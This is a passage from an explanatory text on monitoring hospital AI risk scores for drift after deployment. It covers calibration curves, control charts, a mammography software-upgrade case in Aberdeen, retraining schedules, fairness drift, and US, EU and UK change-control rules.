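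The direct remedy is to give the confirming test to a random sample of patients with low scores. In the example, testing 80 of the 800 should find about two cases, which would suggest 20 missed cases in all. However, the 95 percent interval for that estimate would run from about 2 to 70, so the hospital would need a much larger sample. Nearly everyone in it would have the test without benefiting, which is hard to defend when the test is a biopsy or involves a high dose of radiation.

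Waiting for missed cases to become apparent avoids the unnecessary tests but takes time. MASAI enrolled its last women in December 2022 and reported interval cancers more than three years later. A hospital that relies on follow-up alone may not learn how many cancers a version of the system missed until the vendor has replaced it.

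## Monitoring for drift and controlling later changes

A hospital can find some failures sooner if it keeps checking a score after the formal tests end. It can compare recent scores with recent outcomes, and it can watch figures that don't depend on outcomes, such as the share of patients above a threshold. Both checks look for *drift*, a change over time in patients, equipment, practice or software that alters what a score means.

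### Five kinds of drift

The table starts with the model's pre-tuning scores for 1,000 emergency arrivals. At that point, scores of 2, 10 and 40 percent matched the share of patients at each score who went to intensive care.

| What changes | Triage example | Observed rates in the three groups | Mark on the calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix | A new clinic nearby takes many of the minor injuries | 2, 10 and 40% | Still on the diagonal, with more patients at the high end |
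| Event rate | A milder virus season halves every patient's odds of intensive care | 1, 5 and 25% | Below the diagonal everywhere, slope still 1 |
| Link between findings and outcome | Ordinary wards begin a breathing treatment that used to require intensive care | 2, 10 and 20% | Below the diagonal only at the high end, slope below 1 |
| Equipment | New thermometers read too low, so some feverish patients drop a group | 2.5, 13 and 40% | Above the diagonal at the lower scores, only where staff use the new thermometers |
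| The model | The vendor's tuning changes the three scores to 1, 20 and 80% | 2, 10 and 40% | Any shape, starting on the release date |

A change in case mix alters how many patients get each score, but not how often patients with a given score go to intensive care. If the three groups had 700, 225 and 75 patients, about 67 of them would go to intensive care instead of 51. A manager who compared this year's admissions with last year's might blame the model, but the scores would also add up to about 67, so the ratio of observed to expected events would still be 1. This assumes that the model was right about the patients who have become more common. If it always overstated risk in people over 90, and more of them now arrive, the calibration curve will move.

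Covid-19 produced a large shift in the event rate. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, followed models that predicted 28-day survival for patients at 12 hospitals in New York. Survival was 77.0 percent among the earlier patients and 89.1 percent among the 25,677 later ones. The main model's AUC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758, but the average distance between its predictions and the calibration curve (the ICI) grew from 0.047 to 0.119. Correcting only the intercept reduced the ICI to 0.021, as one would expect if most patients' odds had shifted by a similar factor.

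Equipment can cause drift even when the patients and their treatment stay the same. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) cite a study of nine real cases in which a new way of measuring an input miscalibrated a model.

The calibration curve often can't show why the scores have drifted. Either a milder season or a vendor's update could push the curve below the diagonal, so the hospital also needs to know when the change began and which patients it affected. This requires a dated log of new equipment, new policies and software releases, with the model's version number stored beside every score.

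### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

Researchers in Aberdeen found the cause of a sudden change by looking at dates and machines. They tested a commercial mammography system on 55,916 examinations from three years of screening. The system scores each examination from 0 to 1 and recommends recall above a threshold. It ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the vendor's preset threshold was far too low for this site. In the test set of 45,444 examinations, the system would have recalled 48.3 percent of the women, while the screening service recalled about 5 percent.

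The vendor used a separate set of local examinations to choose a higher threshold. When the researchers plotted the resulting recalls by month, they saw a jump on each of four mammography machines, at different times. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The AI's monthly recall rate roughly tripled, from 8.3 to 13.2 percent with the old software to 23.8 to 38.6 percent with the new, although nobody had changed the AI.

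A change in the women who attended is an unlikely explanation, because the upgrades happened at different times. The first human reader's results also hardly changed, with sensitivity going from 85.4 to 87.9 percent and specificity from 95.1 to 95.6 percent.

The vendor then set one threshold for each version of the machine software, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new.

| | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
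|---|---|---|
| AI, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 of 303 |
| AI, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 of 303 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 of 303 |

The researchers call this step threshold calibration, but it moved only the cut-offs and didn't turn the scores into probabilities. It would have avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. A recall rate of 13.0 percent is still above the 9 percent that British screening standards allow for double reading. The study covers one product at one centre, and the vendor had access to local results when it set the new thresholds. The researchers acknowledge that a hospital without such help might struggle to collect enough cancer cases to set its own.

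### Control charts

A reliable calibration curve needs hundreds of events, so a department can't redraw it every week. A *control chart* is quicker. It compares the number of events in each batch of patients with the number that the scores predict. If the scores are right and the patients' outcomes are independent, the count varies around the sum of the scores with

standard deviation = √(sum of p × (1 − p))

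where p is each patient's score. For the 1,000 arrivals, this gives

√(800 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 150 × 0.10 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.40 × 0.60) = 6.4

Charts usually have alarm limits three standard deviations from the expected count. Here the limits are 51 ± 19.2, so a batch with 71 or more events, or 31 or fewer, triggers an alarm. Chance alone would trigger an alarm in about one in 400 batches.

The chart would flag the tuned model immediately. Its scores predict 78 events, and the lower alarm triggers at 59 or fewer, but only 51 patients went to intensive care. The milder virus season would leave about 28 events per batch and trigger an alarm about three times in four.

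Smaller changes take longer to find. If every patient's risk rose by a fifth, a single batch would have a 9 percent chance of triggering an alarm, and four separate batches would have about a 30 percent chance of triggering at least one. Pooling the four into one batch of 4,000 raises the chance of an alarm to a little over half. The department could run both charts, using the small batches to catch sudden failures and the pooled ones to catch slow drift.

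Totals can also hide an error in one group. After the wards begin the breathing treatment, 41 patients per batch go to intensive care. That total is well inside the limits, although the high group's score is now twice its observed rate. A separate chart for that group, based on 20 expected events, would sound an alarm at 9 or fewer. With about 10 events per batch, the alarm would sound a little under half the time, and pooling two batches would raise that to about 90 percent. But each extra chart adds false alarms. With 20 charts, the department should expect about one false alarm every 20 batches.

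Software can run similar checks continuously. Levy and colleagues measured the ICI over the latest 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and corrected the model whenever the ICI exceeded 0.03. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used a calibration curve that updates with each new outcome. Their detector issues an alert only when the errors grow, and it identifies which recent patients to use for a correction.

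None of these methods can react before the outcomes are known. The delay is a day for intensive care within 24 hours, four weeks for 28-day survival, and years for interval cancers. An alarm may mean that treatment prompted by the score is working, so staff should rule that out before correcting anything.

### Monitoring without outcomes

The jump in recalls at Aberdeen was visible without any cancer results. In one month after an upgrade, the system recalled 79 of 332 women. If the normal rate was 11 percent, the expected number was about 37, and a control chart would have triggered an alarm at 54. The human readers were a useful comparison, because a real rise in cancers should have increased their recalls too.

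Alert counts can give the same kind of warning. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43 percent in the early months of the pandemic. Its users then temporarily switched it off. No one could tell from the count alone whether the extra alerts were wrong, since more patients may have been very ill.

A *domain classifier* checks the inputs instead. The hospital trains a second model to tell recent patients from those in the original training data. An AUC near 0.5 means it can't, and a high AUC means something about the records has changed. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used one on triage records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. From January 2022 onwards, it separated new visits from those of 2018–19 with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The admission model's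 calibration got much worse over the same period. But a domain classifier can't measure how much harm a change does. If the hospital renamed one complaint code, the AUC could approach 1 without any effect on the scores.

To detect a change in the model itself, a hospital can store a fixed set of cases and score them again every night. If a conventional model's scores on those cases change, someone has changed the software. For a language model, the check has to allow for some random variation, because identical requests can produce different decisions, as they did with Jev.

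All of these checks would miss the effect of the breathing treatment, because the same kinds of patients arrive with the same vital signs and receive the same scores. Only the outcomes show that patients scored at 40 percent now have a 20 percent risk.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

A hospital can use confidence scores to estimate accuracy every day without checking any answers, but only if the scores are calibrated. For example, if a system gives 800 answers a confidence of 0.9, about 720 of them should be right. With calibrated risk scores, the sum of the escalated patients' scores is the expected number of true alarms, and dividing that by the sum of all patients' scores gives the expected sensitivity.

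For the tuned model, at the 15 percent threshold, the results look like this.

| | Estimated from the scores | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who go to intensive care | 78 | 51 |
| Of those, escalated | 70 | 35 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 69% |
| Share of escalated patients who go to intensive care | 35% | 17.5% |

The method assumes that the scores are calibrated, so it can't detect when they aren't. Exaggerated scores raise its accuracy estimates. For the chatbot tuned against a proxy scorer, it would have shown a 15-point gain in accuracy when there was none.

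The estimates are sound when only the case mix has changed and each score still corresponds to the same accuracy. To check this, the hospital needs outcome data, and even a modest amount helps. Suppose clinicians grade a random sample of 50 answers rated 0.9 each month. They should find about 5 errors if the rating is right, and a three-sigma alarm goes off at 12. If the true accuracy is 75 percent, the alarm has about a 60 percent chance of going off in the first month and about an 85 percent chance of going off within two.

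### How often to retrain

Once monitoring finds drift, the hospital can recalibrate the scores, refit the whole model, or go back to an earlier version. It can also retrain on a schedule without waiting for an alarm. Williams and colleagues simulated such schedules on 409,307 visits, using a model that predicted from triage records whether a child would be admitted. They compared nine schedules, from weekly to every three years, with a *static* model, which they never retrained.

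| Average over five years | Weekly retraining | Static model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| Brier score | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| ECE | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.034 | 0.321 |
| Error in predicted daily admissions | 2.6 beds | 7.7 beds |

The static model had become worse than the averages suggest. At a hospital that admits about 38 children a day, its bed error grew from 2.7 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, nearly all of it from predicting too few admissions. Its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 over the same years.

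Monthly retraining had a bed error of 2.7, close to the weekly result, and yearly retraining had 4.1. Williams and colleagues call the monthly schedule non-inferior, but they base this on finding no significant difference from weekly retraining, not on a margin set in advance. Retraining every three months did slightly worse than retraining every six, so the results probably depend partly on which dates the retraining happened to fall on.

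The bed errors look too small to be daily errors. With 187 visits a day and a Brier score of 0.113, chance would make the daily count differ from the prediction by about 3.7 beds on average, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. Errors in opposite directions may have cancelled over each week before the researchers took the absolute value. The comparison between schedules should still hold, but a bed manager would see larger daily errors.

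More importantly, the study didn't test recalibration alone. The intercept of 0.321 suggests that a simple correction would have removed much of the static model's bias, though it couldn't have restored the lost AUC.

### When refitting makes a model worse

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared the two approaches by simulating updates from 2010 to 2015 to a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. One strategy, *closed testing*, runs a series of statistical tests to choose between leaving the model alone, recalibrating it and refitting it. The figures below are for quarterly updates that used only the newest quarter's patients.

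| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Correct the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Correct intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Closed testing | Varies | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 |
| Refit everything | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each of the 15 numbers estimated in a full refit. The refitted model mostly fit chance patterns in one quarter that didn't recur in the next. A slope of 0.02 means that its scores varied widely between patients whose actual risks were almost the same. If it gave one patient a 50 percent risk and another 10 percent, the first patient's actual odds of dying would be only about 5 percent higher.

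Adding the previous seven quarters to each refit raised the slope to 0.76 and brought the Brier score level with that of recalibration. The number of events per update therefore explains much of the apparent conflict with Perth, where about 265 children were admitted in an average week and each retraining could also use older visits. A small department that copied Perth's weekly schedule could end up with a model like the refitted transplant model.

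The transplant simulation also used outcomes earlier than a real programme could. It corrected the model with one-year survival results from one quarter's patients before testing it on the next quarter's, but in practice those results would have arrived a year later.

Levy and colleagues' covid models support starting with the smallest correction. For their decision-tree model, correcting the intercept reduced the ICI from 0.109 to 0.015, as much as full re-estimation did. Re-estimation also lowered the AUC from 0.762 to 0.749.

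Jenkins and colleagues argue for going further, with models that update continually. Fixed models can go a long time between updates. The second version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, came about 13 years after the first, while QRISK is updated every year. Even a newly fitted model can be out of date. If an event becomes steadily more common over five years of training data, the model's predictions will match the rate in the middle of that period and understate the current rate.

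They also acknowledge the drawbacks of continual updating. A patient whose condition hasn't changed may get a different score next week, the software needs a constant supply of good data, and researchers have few methods for validating a model that keeps changing. They suggest validating the updating system as a whole instead of each version. For a triage score, that seems safe only if the system is limited to small, bounded corrections. An automatic refit can reorder the queue, and the hospital would have no frozen version to test before patients were affected.

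### Fairness drift

An update that improves a model on average may help some patients more than others. Davis and colleagues studied this with records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict readmission, death and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models from 2014 to 2023. In a second set of models, a drift detector triggered recalibration whenever overall calibration got worse, which happened six times for readmission, twice for death and four times for pneumonia.

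Updating the models had inconsistent effects on the gaps in accuracy between groups. As the original models aged, the difference in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Updating returned the difference almost to its original size for readmission, reduced the widening for death, and had no detectable effect for pneumonia. In the original pneumonia model, accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating raised accuracy in both groups, but the gap between them remained.

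For pneumonia, by contrast, calibration without updates stayed stable for women and worsened for men, so the two groups became more alike. The updates then helped men more than women, which widened the gap again. Men had 91 percent of the operations, so any correction fitted to all patients mostly reflected men's data.

The gap had narrowed only because predictions for men got worse, so its reopening is not evidence that women were harmed. A hospital should therefore track each group's calibration as well as the difference between groups. Differences in accuracy need careful interpretation, because accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common the event is. Women in this study had fewer complications than men, which would produce different accuracies even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

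A separate control chart for each group can help. It would show within one batch of 1,000 that risk was understated for patients who came by ambulance, though a small group would take much longer to fill a batch.

### How US rules treat a changed model

In the United States, a manufacturer can get some future changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the product, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA first finalised this guidance in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control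 Plan Guidance* (2024), and the current version dates from August 2025.

For example, a vendor's plan might allow yearly retraining on scans from new machines, provided that sensitivity on a fixed number of emergencies stays above a stated limit. Replacing the underlying language model wouldn't be covered unless the plan included it. Such a plan speeds up useful corrections, but it also lets a retrained model reach a hospital without a new FDA review. The hospital should ask to see the plan's tests and limits, and then compare the two versions itself.

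The rules for monitoring are less developed. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how hospitals and manufacturers measure performance and detect drift in real use, with comments due by 1 December 2025. The agency noted that evaluations of many devices rely mainly on past data or static benchmarks. The request is neither draft nor final guidance. Separate guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency made finishing this guidance a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

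Generative AI is at an even earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that covers monitoring after release, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on it. In December, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reported a new FDA contract for tracking AI devices in use. More than 1,600 authorised devices are available, and regulators have had no central way to follow their performance.

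### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. If the system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications, which is similar to how the FDA's plans work. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's duties. The Act also requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life.

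Most of this doesn't bind triage vendors yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes emergency patient triage, while AI built into a medical device generally falls under the later date. A vendor whose product fits both descriptions would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

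Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The monitoring duties therefore probably have little practical effect on triage systems before those dates. Their eventual scope is also uncertain because the amendments let the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. By October 2026, only one of the supporting technical standards, on quality management, had appeared. Existing EU law already requires medical device manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

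In Great Britain, stricter monitoring duties for medical device manufacturers took effect in June 2025. The regulator, the MHRA, has also published non-binding principles on change control plans with its American and Canadian counterparts. The MHRA is still developing its approach to generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes British and American officials discussing better-suited frameworks at a conference in October 2026.

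A hospital can write its own change plan without waiting for these rules, and it needs one for the prompts and thresholds that its staff control. The plan might let an analyst correct the intercept after a check on recent arrivals, but require a full comparison on held-out patients for any change that can reorder the queue. It should name someone who can switch the score off. The vendor's contract should guarantee notice of every release and access to the old version until the comparison is finished.
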